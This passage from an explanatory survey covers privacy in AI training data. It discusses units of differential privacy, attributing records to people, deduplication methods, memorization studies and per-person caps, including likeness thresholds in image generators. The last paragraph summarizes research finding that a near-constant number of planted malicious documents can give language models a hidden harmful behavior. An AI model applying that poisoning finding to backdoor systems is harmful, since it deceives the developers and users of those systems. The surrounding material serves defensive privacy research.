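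This does not hide the pattern of who wrote to whom. A stronger definition, node DP, compares the dataset with one from which a person and all their emails are missing. This is harder to satisfy, as the five emails show. If A is removed, emails 1 and 2 go too, and the greedy method keeps 3, 4 and 5, which adds an email between B and C that did not involve A. In a large network, such changes can spread from person to person, so the two training sets might differ by many more than k records.

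Fixed-graph DP avoids the problem because the greedy method doesn't use the emails' text. If only the text differs, the method makes the same selection, and the two training sets differ in at most k places. Ganesh and colleagues know of no practical way to train a language model with node DP. They think a realistic attack on the gap between the two definitions is quite unlikely, but they leave the question open.

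A larger gap remains because attribution leaves out people who are discussed in an email but did not send or receive it. If C and D discuss B's surgery in email 5, the email counts as their data, not B's. Brown and colleagues anticipated this problem when they considered counting whole conversations as a person's data, noting that Alice's divorce would still come up in a conversation she was not part of. Counting recipients would protect Ana in emails sent to her, which is a substantial improvement on counting senders, but it would not help the Enron employee's wife.

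### One patient in several hospitals

The word "user" is particularly confusing in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model, each using its own data and sending only weight updates. A user is roughly a person when the parties are phones, but an institution with thousands of patients when they are hospitals, and one patient may have records at several hospitals.

*Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) shows that neither common unit of privacy covers all the data of a patient whose records are spread across several hospitals. Record-level DP covers one entry in a long medical history. User-level DP covers everything at one hospital but nothing at the others. The paper defines subject-level DP, in which neighboring datasets differ by all the data about one individual, wherever it is held.

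In their methods, each hospital limits the influence of its own patients, so the hospitals do not need to match their patient lists. The guarantee therefore has to allow for a patient who appears at every hospital, whose privacy losses add up. If s hospitals take part in each round, keeping the same guarantee requires either more noise or fewer rounds of training, by a factor of √s. With 16 hospitals, that means a quarter as many rounds.

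*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) measures this risk with a simple form of user inference, which counts how many of a person's samples the model's loss is below a threshold for. On a dataset of handwriting, the attack reached an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, after the researchers set the threshold using as few as five people whose membership in the training data they knew.

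A model that the parties trained together revealed more about who was in the data than the models each party trained alone did. It was no safer than a model trained on all the data in one place. The attack worked less well on a dataset where people's data was very similar, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding about distinctive writers.

### Names, aliases and group photographs

Hospital records are linked to patients and emails have headers that identify the sender, but a page from the open web often isn't linked to an account or a named author. Brown and colleagues think it is typically impossible to unambiguously assign the information in web datasets to specific owners.

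Searching for a person's name finds only some of their records. A friend who writes "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" has revealed Alice's secret without naming her. Two people may also share a name, and one person may write under an alias. If software treats two women called Ana as one person, they share a cap of ten records, which loses some data but keeps each of them within the cap. If it treats Ana and her alias as two people, she can have twenty records. A developer who cares mostly about privacy should therefore merge identities when in doubt, although merging everyone with a common name could discard a lot of data.

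Photographs raise the same problems. The photographer, the person who uploaded the picture and the people in it may all be different. If a group photograph counts against everyone in it, the greedy method will reach it late and often drop it. A picture can also be revealing without showing anyone. Ponomareva and colleagues mention a photograph of someone's kitchen, which exposes their home even if every face is blurred.

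### The intrusion needed to protect someone

To limit the number of photographs of each person, a developer would have to know who is in each one. Ponomareva and colleagues note that using face recognition to group the pictures may itself create privacy problems, or may be impossible. Ganesh and colleagues assume that the information linking records to people already exists, as it does for email. For faces, they suggest it may be better to assume that each person contributes a limited number of pictures, or to count each picture against only one person.

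An email provider already knows who sent each message to whom, so it learns nothing new by attributing messages to people. But a developer who grouped hundreds of millions of web photographs by face would create a new biometric index, and a leak of that index could do more harm than the model it was meant to make safer. Blurring faces, as CommonPool's curators tried to do, works against attribution because a face that is no longer visible can't be matched.

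Text has the same problem. To find the 60 messages that mention Ana, a developer would need a list of her names, accounts and aliases, and a record of everyone who discusses her. *PIMENTO* proposes turning text into a structured database before applying any privacy rule. This makes a person's data much easier to find, whether to protect it or for any other purpose. Even the hypergraph of an email dataset alone is sensitive, and Ganesh and colleagues advise keeping it confidential.

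Ponomareva and colleagues recommend choosing a unit pragmatically, based on the sensitivity of the data and the likely attacks, and publishing the compromises. They also suggest testing what the formal unit does not cover. For example, a developer whose guarantee covers one record per username could measure how much the model reveals about a person who supplied ten records.

### Two rules for Ana

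Suppose a developer has already removed the copies of Ana's biography and sets a cap of 10. Of her 400 records, 151 remain: one biography, 90 posts and 60 messages by other people.

If the developer counts only the posts she wrote toward her limit, it drops 80 of them and keeps 10. The biography and the 60 messages stay, so 71 records by or about her remain in the training set. A DP guarantee based on this rule would cover the 10 posts, and D′ would still contain the other 61 records.

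If everything by or about her counts, 10 records remain, and the selection method determines which ones. Each of the 60 messages also counts toward the limit of the person who wrote it, whereas her posts and biography, if they involve nobody else, count only toward hers. The greedy method would therefore fill her 10 places from the posts and biography and drop all 60 messages. A random choice would keep about four of the messages, so one containing her home address would have roughly a 7% chance of staying.

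Under the broader rule, the writers of those 60 messages also lose them from the training set, even if they are well below their own caps. If the training set were a town's local news, the rule would remove nearly every article that mentions the mayor. The figure of 10 is also correct only if attribution found every record about Ana. If five of the messages call her only "she" and the software missed them, 15 records about her would remain, but the guarantee would cover only 10.

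## Removing repeated copies

Deduplication software searches for text or pictures that appear more than once and keeps one copy of each. Deciding what counts as a copy is the hard part. Ana's biography is on 250 sites, and some may have updated her job title, cut a sentence or surrounded the text with their own menus and headlines.

### Exact matches

The method that takes the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number, so the software can go through the dataset once and drop any text whose number it has already recorded. To save memory, it can store the numbers in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that the creators of Dolma, a public training dataset, removed repeated documents and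 paragraphs this way.

Matching documents by hash misses any copy that someone has edited, because changing a single character changes the hash. RealNews, a dataset of news articles, had already been deduplicated by hashing the first 100 characters of each article and dropping the matches. Using better tools, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) identified 13.6% of the remaining articles as near-duplicates. News sites often reprint an agency's story with a slightly different opening, which is enough to change the hash.

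Many pages also share only a passage. To find repeated passages, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. The software joins the whole dataset into one long sequence, takes the text from each position to the end, and sorts these pieces alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted pieces are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Pieces that begin the same way end up side by side. Here "ana" comes just before "anana", which shows that the string "ana" occurs twice. The software can therefore find every repeated passage in one pass down the list, without comparing each passage with all the others. It stores only the starting positions of the pieces (6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3). Building the array for C4, a 350-gigabyte dataset of web text, took less than 12 hours on one large machine.

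Lee and colleagues counted a passage as a duplicate if at least 50 tokens matched. They had found no false matches among the 25-token passages they inspected, and doubled that length to be safe. The method removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4, even though the dataset's creators had already used hashes to remove repeated paragraphs. One 61-word sentence of wedding advice occurred 61,036 times. But the method doesn't remove repeated text shorter than 50 tokens, so if Ana put the same phone number under all 90 of her posts, every copy would remain.

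### Near matches

Two versions of a text can share most of their wording without sharing any long passage. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of short word sequences that both documents contain by the number that at least one contains.

Suppose one site has "Ana teaches chemistry at the city college" and another has "Ana teaches chemistry at the state college". Each sentence contains six pairs of neighboring words. The sentences share four pairs and contain eight distinct pairs between them, so their Jaccard index is 4/8 = 0.5.

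Calculating this for every pair of documents in a large dataset would take far too long. MinHash estimates it from a short signature for each document. To make the signature, the software uses a hash function to give each word pair a number, which in effect puts the word pairs in random order, and keeps only the lowest number in each document. It repeats this with other hash functions. The table shows four hash functions, with invented values.

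| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana teaches | both | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| teaches chemistry | both | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| chemistry at | both | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| at the | both | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| the city | city version | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| city college | city version | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| the state | state version | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| state college | state version | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
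| **Lowest, city version** | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Lowest, state version** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two minimums agree whenever the lowest-numbered of the eight pairs appears in both sentences. The chance of that is 4/8, which is the Jaccard index. Here the minimums agree for two of the four hash functions, so the estimate is also 0.5. With so few functions, an estimate could easily be far off.

Lee and colleagues used sequences of five words and 9,000 hash functions, which they divided into 450 groups of 20. Two documents became a possible match if all 20 minimums agreed in at least one group. For documents with Jaccard index s, the probability of this is

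1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is about 2% at s = 0.6, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. The software then calculated the true index for each possible match and kept only pairs above 0.8 that also passed a check on the number of edits separating them.

Changing a few words can put a copy below that threshold. A 200-word biography contains 196 five-word sequences, and changing one word alters five of them. If a site changes five words (2.5%) spread evenly through the text, the two versions share 171 of their 221 different sequences, and the index is 0.77. The unchanged stretches are only about 32 words long, which is usually less than 50 tokens, so the suffix array would probably miss the copy too. MinHash would also miss an exact copy of the biography inside a much longer page, because it compares whole documents, but the suffix array would find it.

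Another approach compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes so that similar items get similar lists. This can match a reworded biography with the original even if they share few phrases. But it might also treat two of Ana's posts on the same subject, or the biographies of two colleagues, as copies. Lowering the similarity required for a match catches more paraphrases but also deletes more distinct information.

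Embeddings are especially useful for pictures, since resizing a photograph changes its data without visibly changing the image. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings to compare 8 million images from LAION, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. It found about 50 groups of at least 250 nearly identical images, about 45,000 images in total.

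### Language models trained without the copies

To measure the effect on memorization, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. They generated 100,000 samples from each without a prompt and measured how much of the output belonged to a 50-token copy of training text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel later generated a million samples from two of the same models and counted the distinct 400-character training passages in the output.

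| Training data | Share of output copied | Distinct training passages in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1,427,212 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | Not tested |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 68,090 |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 20, mainly because models reproduce repeated text far more often than its share of the data would suggest. Kandpal and colleagues found that several models trained on web text generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

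This looks much steeper than the rise Carlini and colleagues found in the Pile, but they gave their model the opening of each passage, while Kandpal and colleagues let theirs generate freely. Someone who already has the first lines of Ana's biography can extract the rest with fewer repeated copies in the training data.

Deduplication was also less effective when Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the opening of a passage. If the passage had copies in the original data, the model trained on that data closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data still copied such passages more often than passages that were unique in the original data, a sign that the search had missed some duplicates. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same models, suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some.

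The rare copies that a deduplicated model produces can still be recognizable. Kandpal and colleagues ran membership tests on generated text to separate copied passages from new ones. Deduplication lowered the AUC of two simple tests from 76% to 67% and from 86% to 68%, but the AUC of a test that used a reference model barely changed, from 88% to 87%.

Training for longer can undo some of the benefit of removing copies. When Kandpal and colleagues doubled the number of passes over the data, the model reproduced training passages about three times as often, whether or not those passages had copies. If a developer reduces Ana's biography to one record but makes ten passes over the data, the model still trains on it ten times.

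The effect on quality was small and mostly good. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Deduplication left it about the same on most test text and lowered it by up to 10% in some cases, with a training set up to 19% smaller. However, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that small models trained for many passes over 100 million tokens had a higher test loss when those tokens came from a deduplicated version of C4. The test text came from ordinary C4, and Lee and colleagues had found that deduplicated models do worse on test passages with copies in the original training data. Some of the extra loss may therefore be due to reduced memorization rather than a loss of skill.

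Removing repeated passages could also cause problems that perplexity does not measure. A credit line often appears on many pages, so it could be deleted while the text it credits stays. Models also need to memorize some facts to answer questions without looking anything up, and removing repetition could make that harder. Lee and colleagues mention both problems but did not test for them.

### Pictures and their captions

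An image dataset can repeat a picture, a caption or both. Somepalli and colleagues saw Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce some of the heavily duplicated LAION images, but only from groups of duplicates whose captions were also similar. Version 2.1, which was trained on deduplicated images, reproduced almost none of the images in those groups.

Version 2.1 still reproduced other training images. When the researchers gave it 100,000 prompts from real users, about 1,200 of its pictures (1.2%) were similar enough to a training image to be likely copies. The true rate could be lower, because some of the matches were only plain textures, or higher, because the search covered just 40% of the training images and so must have missed some copies.

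To separate the two kinds of repetition, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned version 2.1 on small datasets in which some images appeared more often than others. When each repeated image kept the same caption, the model copied more. With up to 20 different captions per image, the model copied less, and copying fell as the image became more frequent, although picture quality suffered somewhat. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. By that comparison, a photograph that always appears with the same unusual caption is easy to retrieve.

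Developers can reduce copying without finding every duplicate image. In *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), more general captions lowered a replication score from 0.66 to 0.45, with almost no change in image quality. But these experiments measured copying of particular pictures, not imitation.

### Copies that survive the search

Text that escapes deduplication can still contribute to memorization. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes compared with an exact one. They further trained four models on data containing planted 100-token sequences and altered versions of them, then ran membership tests on the originals. They compared the results with those for known numbers of exact copies and gave each altered version a value, where 1 means the same effect as an exact copy and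 0 means no effect.

| Alteration | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

MinHash and the suffix array could both miss a version of Ana's biography with 2.5% of its words changed, yet by this measure that version would count for well over half an exact copy. If 250 sites each changed a tenth of the words, their versions together might contribute as much as 150 exact copies.

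The low value for paraphrases applies to memorization of one exact sequence, which Shilov and colleagues tested and which depends mostly on shared tokens. It is compatible with the finding, from Hubble and from Allen-Zhu and Li, that varied wording helps a model learn facts about a person. A paraphrase does little to help a model recite Ana's biography, but it can still help the model state where she works.

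Altered copies are common in real datasets. SlimPajama, a training dataset of 627 billion tokens, contains many even though its creators removed near-identical documents. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times each and scanned 5% of the data for variants. They estimated that each sequence had another 4,000 versions within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing exact 50-token repeats would leave about 2,500 versions per sequence within 20 edits. Many variants come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French towns that differ only in the name and a few details. Most personal text will have far fewer variants, because the researchers chose heavily repeated text. However, staff pages and directory entries also tend to follow templates.

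Near-copies also help explain how a model can reproduce text that its developer has deleted. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and found 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch.

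The new model still completed about 40% of these sequences. For every completed sequence that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found a near-duplicate that the deletion had missed. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the share to about 1%. What remained was mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with another model, reports that much of the memorized text in that model's data was software licenses and other boilerplate.

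A developer may therefore be right in telling Ana that the exact text of her biography is no longer in the data, and still release a model that can recite it. Record-level DP would not fully solve this. Kandpal and colleagues point out that near-copies can have a large combined effect even when each record's effect is small, and they recommend deduplicating before private training too.

### One person's removal and another's exposure

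Deleting a record can also change the risk to people whose data stays. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* using image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories rather than generate them. They trained many classifiers on 50,000 small pictures, found the 5,000 that a membership test could most easily identify as training data, and trained again without them.

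At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the test originally identified 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept. The researchers expected the rate for those 45,000 to stay at about 0.1% after the deletion, but it rose to 0.6%. Pictures that had been safe were now the unusual ones, and the model memorized more about them. In one example, deleting ten carefully chosen pictures raised the test's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%. Deleting 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect, which rules out the smaller dataset as the cause.

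The effect persisted after deduplication, which itself made some pictures easier to identify. When a picture has a duplicate in the data, training without one copy produces much the same model, so it is hard to tell whether that copy was there. But duplicates do not protect a person whose copies are all present or all absent. As Carlini and colleagues note, telling two copies from none is easier than telling one from none. Each extra copy of Ana's biography would therefore make it easier to detect whether the biography was in the data at all.

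Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in text generation. They inserted email addresses from the Enron data into Wikipedia articles, each address only once, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model on them. They used 25,000 prompts to find addresses the model would output, deleted those addresses from the training data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model output addresses that the previous one had not. They had to delete and retrain four times before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

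Chance differences between training runs could not explain this, because models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses. The effect also did not depend on deleting the most exposed addresses, since deleting a random tenth revealed new ones too. The newly exposed addresses had been among the more predictable ones from the start, so they were probably already close to being extractable.

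Adding other people's data can also expose someone. The model revealed 57 addresses when its training data included half of them, and 283 when it included all of them. Some of the additional addresses it revealed were already in the smaller dataset. Overlapping names seem to be one cause. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses that the model revealed only after further training on other text. When they removed text with matching names from that further training, the model no longer revealed 167 of them. Ana's address could therefore become easier to extract when the data includes more people called Ana.

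Deduplication cannot prevent any of this, since each address occurred only once. A differential privacy (DP) guarantee covering everything one person contributed would limit it, because adding or removing that person's data could only slightly change the chance that training produces a model that reveals Ana's address.

### What is left of Ana's 400 records

If the software recognizes all 250 biographies as copies, it keeps one, and a model becomes much less likely to recite it. That benefit alone justifies including deduplication in any training pipeline, since it takes little compute and seldom harms quality. But the biography, which her employer wrote for the public, may have been the least sensitive thing about her in the data.

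Deduplication leaves the other 150 records in the data. A message containing her home address had no copies to remove, and the facts that several records share and the style of her 90 posts also remain.

Deduplication limits how often a model trains on the same text, but not how many different texts are by or about one person. Ana's records fell from 400 to 151 only because most of them were copies. Someone with 400 different posts would keep all 400. To limit a person's total, a developer has to count the records that belong to that person, whether or not any two are alike.

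## Capping the number of records per person

A per-person cap allows each person at most k records in the training set, even if those records are all different. Researchers in differential privacy (DP) use caps because the noise DP requires grows with the number of records one person may have, and most of the theory about choosing k comes from their work. A developer could also set a cap without adding noise, hoping that a model cannot learn much about anyone from a few records. The most detailed evidence on whether that is true concerns photographs of famous people.

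### From a full dataset to a capped one

The developer first removes copies, lists the people whose limit each record counts toward, and counts the records for each person. The developer then chooses k, the maximum number of records per person, selects the records to keep, and trains the model on them.

The cap works better if the developer removes duplicates first. A random ten of Ana's 400 records would include about six copies of her staff biography. Removing the extra copies after sampling would leave her with about five records instead of ten. If the developer never removed them, the model would train on her biography about six times in every pass over the data.

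The developer must also decide which k records to keep. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, keep the first k. For Ana, those might be her oldest posts or, in a dataset sorted by website, posts from a single forum. Choosing at random would avoid such skews. Ganesh and colleagues also tested a version of their greedy method that may keep the same record more than once, as long as nobody exceeds the cap. This evens out people's contributions and reduces the noise that DP needs. Without noise, repeating records would be a poor idea because it could duplicate a person's only record.

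*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) develops a softer alternative, which keeps all of a person's records but gives each one less weight. In a simple version, each of Ana's 151 records would count as one-fifteenth of a record, for a total of about ten. The model would then learn a little from everything she wrote. But the message with her home address would stay in the training data, whereas a random cap of ten would probably remove it.

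Capping also conflicts with data minimization, the principle that an organization should hold no more personal data than it needs. As *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, the developer has to keep identifiers that it could otherwise delete.

### Choosing k when the developer adds noise

Amin and colleagues explain the choice of k with a much simpler task than training a model, which is to publish a total under DP. Suppose a developer wants to announce how many records a dataset contains. It adds random noise to hide whether any one person is included, so the noise has to match the largest number of records one person could add. Without a cap, that number has no limit. If the developer counts at most T records per person, the average size of the noise is T/ε, and the expected error is at most

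T/ε + (records left out because of the cap)

The best T depends on how many people would exceed it. Suppose that Ana has 400 records, 20 people have 50 each and 979 people have 10 each, which makes 11,190 in all. With ε = 0.1, the two parts of the error are:

| Cap (T) | Average noise | Records left out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 500 | 350 | 850 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,190 | 1,290 |
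| 5 | 50 | 6,190 | 6,240 |

Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε to the noise, here 10, and recovers one record from each person still above the cap. When the cap is between 10 and 50, 21 people are above it, so raising it reduces the error. Once the cap reaches 50, only Ana is above it, so raising it further increases the error. In general, the best cap is the record count of the person ranked 1/ε (rounded up) from the top. It does not depend on how far anyone exceeds the cap, so it would still be 50 if Ana had 4,000 records.

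A common rule of thumb sets the cap at the median person's count. Amin and colleagues tested this cap and one at the 95th percentile on MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 people. Each fixed percentile worked well for one value of ε and badly for others. Developers also can't take the best cap directly from the data, because a cap based on exact counts could reveal something about a person. They have to estimate it privately or rely on prior knowledge.

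The best rule also depends on the task. When estimating an average, a developer can limit the number of values per person, the size of each value, or both. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies the combination with the smallest worst-case error. In experiments, that combination also performed much better than an established method.

### What a cap removes

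When the task is to train a model, a cap does more than shrink the dataset. It changes the mix of people in it. In the example above, Ana supplied 3.6% of the records before the cap of 50 and 0.5% afterwards, while the share from people with ten records each rose from 87% to 90%. Amin and colleagues define the resulting bias as

sum over all people of (share after the cap − share before) × (the model's average loss on that person's data)

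People with many records often differ from occasional contributors, so a capped model will tend to do worse on whatever the most active people write about. If everyone's data were statistically alike, the loss would be the same for each person and the changes in share would cancel out. A capped model will also learn less about the people others write about most. For example, a cap of ten that counted every record about a person would leave a head of state with no more records than a private citizen who posts occasionally.

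For losses between 0 and 1, Amin and colleagues show that the bias adds at most 2√(1 − f) to the model's loss, where f is the fraction of records that remain. In the example, the cap of 50 keeps 97% of the records, so the bias adds at most 0.35. This bound is too loose to predict a real model's performance, but it shows that a cap harms the model less when few of the records belong to people above the cap.

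In simulations where a few people supplied much of the data, the best cap at ε = 1 restricted only two to eight people. Such a mild cap does not protect anyone by itself. In this theory, the noise provides the protection, and the cap only reduces how much noise is needed. Without noise, the most accurate choice is to have no cap at all, so a developer cannot use the theory to work out how low a cap must be to protect people by itself.

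### How many photographs make a likeness

One possible basis for a cap without noise is the imitation threshold, the number of training images of a person above which a model begins to produce their likeness. To measure it directly, researchers would have to train a series of models on datasets that differ only in how many pictures of that person they contain. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated that this would cost about $10 million, and instead compared people who already appeared different numbers of times in the same model's training data.

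The researchers assembled four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. To count a person's photographs, they searched the training captions for the name, then used face-matching software to compare each picture with up to ten reference photographs. For artists, they used similar software to compare styles. These comparisons were necessary because only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or style actually showed it.

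Each model then generated 1,000 pictures per name, using five prompts such as one requesting a close-up headshot. A person's imitation score is the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs most like them. Verma and colleagues sorted the names by image count and used a change-detection algorithm to find the first point where the average score shifted markedly. They repeated this on 1,000 random subsets of the names and averaged the results.

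| Model | Images in its training dataset | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

These averages are less exact than they look. The estimate for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 varied by about 85 images from one subset to another. The 2024 preprint of the study covered only the three Stable Diffusion models and gave a single estimate for each set. Its thresholds ranged from 234 to 527 images for faces and from 112 to 241 for art styles. Five of the six art-style thresholds were below the range of 200 to 600 given in the preprint's abstract.

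Fifteen people rated 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities for likeness on a five-point scale, to check the scores against human judgment. Half of the celebrities were above the threshold and half below. The ratings correlated closely with the imitation scores (0.85), and the threshold matched the raters' judgments of likeness for 82.5% of the celebrities. For art styles, a single expert judged 20 artists, and the threshold matched 95% of those judgments. The threshold is therefore a fairly good predictor of what people recognize.

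Politicians had lower thresholds than celebrities in every model. Verma and colleagues suggest this is because politicians appeared alone in about twice as many photographs. Cacee Cobb, a celebrity, had 706 photographs, well above the threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly.

### Why a threshold is not a safe cap

Famous people may have clearer portraits or better captions as well as more photographs, so these comparisons between people cannot prove that the number of photographs makes the difference, or that a cap of 200 would prevent a model from drawing anyone's face. Verma and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with ten politicians who became prominent after the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was collected. They fine-tuned the model separately for each politician, making one pass over 10,000 images,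 of which between 50 and 800 were photographs of that person and the rest were random.

| Photographs of the politician | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Politicians above the threshold in the original model had an average score of 0.26, so Verma and colleagues treat 250 photographs as the threshold in this experiment. That is close to the 234 they had estimated for this model by comparing people. The experiment is good evidence that more photographs cause a closer likeness, but the score rises gradually, with no jump at 250. At 150 photographs it was already 73% of the level that counts as imitation. A cap just below the threshold would make likenesses less accurate, but some people might still be recognizable.

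The method also assumes that every photograph of a person contributes equally. To test this, Verma and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 400 photographs for each of five politicians and fine-tuned a model on each sample. The scores for any one politician varied by only 0.02 to 0.03, which shows that one random set of 400 is about as good as another, because strong and weak photographs average out. Individual photographs may still contribute unequally, and the results for people who mostly appear in groups suggest that they do. A cap of 200 that happened to keep only clear portraits could therefore leave a closer likeness than 400 group photographs.

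The counts also miss photographs whose captions don't name the person. Verma and colleagues used their face-matching software to look for ten very famous people in 100,000 random training images. It found 120 matches, but only six had captions that mentioned the person. The researchers consider the omission small because the missed photographs of any one person made up at most 0.05% of the sample. However, the missed photographs made up 95% of the matches. Some matches may have been strangers who looked similar, and photographs without a name probably do less to connect a face with that name. Even so, a developer who counted captions could leave many more photographs of a person in the data than the cap allows.

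Counting photographs by name can also miss those captioned with a different spelling. The actor Thandiwe Newton had 172 photographs under that name, well below the threshold, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew her much more accurately than people with similar counts. Her score was 0.26, while theirs were 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 photographs used the spelling Thandie Newton, bringing her total to 12,349. The model's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, represented the two spellings almost identically. A cap of 200 applied to each spelling separately would have kept 372 photographs of her. Most of the celebrities with few counted photographs but high scores also had other names.

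The four models are also small and old by current standards. Verma and colleagues chose them because their training data was open, and counting a person's photographs requires a dataset that can be searched. They warn that the thresholds may not apply to larger models or datasets. Larger language models need fewer copies to memorize a text, so larger image models might also need fewer photographs to learn a face. The thresholds apply only to pretraining, and people who fine-tune a released model can produce a likeness from about 20 images.

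### Faces that nobody requested by name

A model can reveal that it was trained on pictures of a person even if it never linked their face to a name. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce pictures that a second network mistakes for real ones, while the second network is trained to tell the two apart. GANs that generate faces often take no text prompt, and their output is supposed to show people who do not exist.

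Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, tested whether these faces are really new. Their attack uses photographs of a person to determine whether a GAN was trained on other photographs of that person. It succeeded on several face datasets and with several ways of training the GAN. This is the visual counterpart of the user inference attack on writing.

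Webster and colleagues also found that someone with an unusually large number of photographs could be at risk even in a dataset with many different people. Making the dataset more varied is therefore not enough to protect that person, while a cap directly limits how many of their photographs are included. But developers cannot use Verma and colleagues' thresholds to choose the cap, because those thresholds measure what a model produces when given a name.

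A collection of medical scans could pose a similar problem if some patients have many scans. Deduplication would probably keep two scans of the same patient taken a year apart because they are not copies, even though both may show the same distinctive anatomy. Capping the number of scans per patient would limit this repetition if the scans still carried a patient identifier.

### A fixed number or a share of the data

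A developer can define a cap as a number of records, such as ten, or as a share of the dataset, such as one record in a million. A cap defined as a share allows more records per person as the dataset grows. A cap of one in a million would allow 400 photographs of each person in the smallest dataset that Verma and colleagues studied and 5,850 in the largest.

For DP, Amin and colleagues show that both kinds of cap cause error that more data does not remove, assuming each person keeps supplying the same proportion of the data as it grows. If the cap is a fixed share of the dataset, the most active people keep the same influence, and the noise needed to hide them never becomes negligible. If the cap is a fixed number of records, more and more people reach it until everyone has the same number, which biases the dataset away from its original mix. A cap that grows more slowly than the dataset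 reduces the effect of the noise but still increases the bias. Amin and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no method can avoid this error entirely. The problem should be milder if the dataset grows mainly by adding new people.

Evidence on memorization supports setting the cap as a share of the dataset in some cases. The planted texts in Hubble had less effect in a larger dataset, so Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text. By that reasoning, a developer who moved from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens could raise Ana's cap from 10 to 50 records without increasing the risk.

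*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), however, gives evidence against defining the cap as a share of the dataset. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, adding malicious documents meant to give the models a hidden, harmful behavior. The number of malicious documents needed was nearly the same throughout, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A cap set as a share of the dataset would let a malicious contributor add over 40 times as many documents to the largest dataset as to the smallest, even though the attack would need hardly any more.

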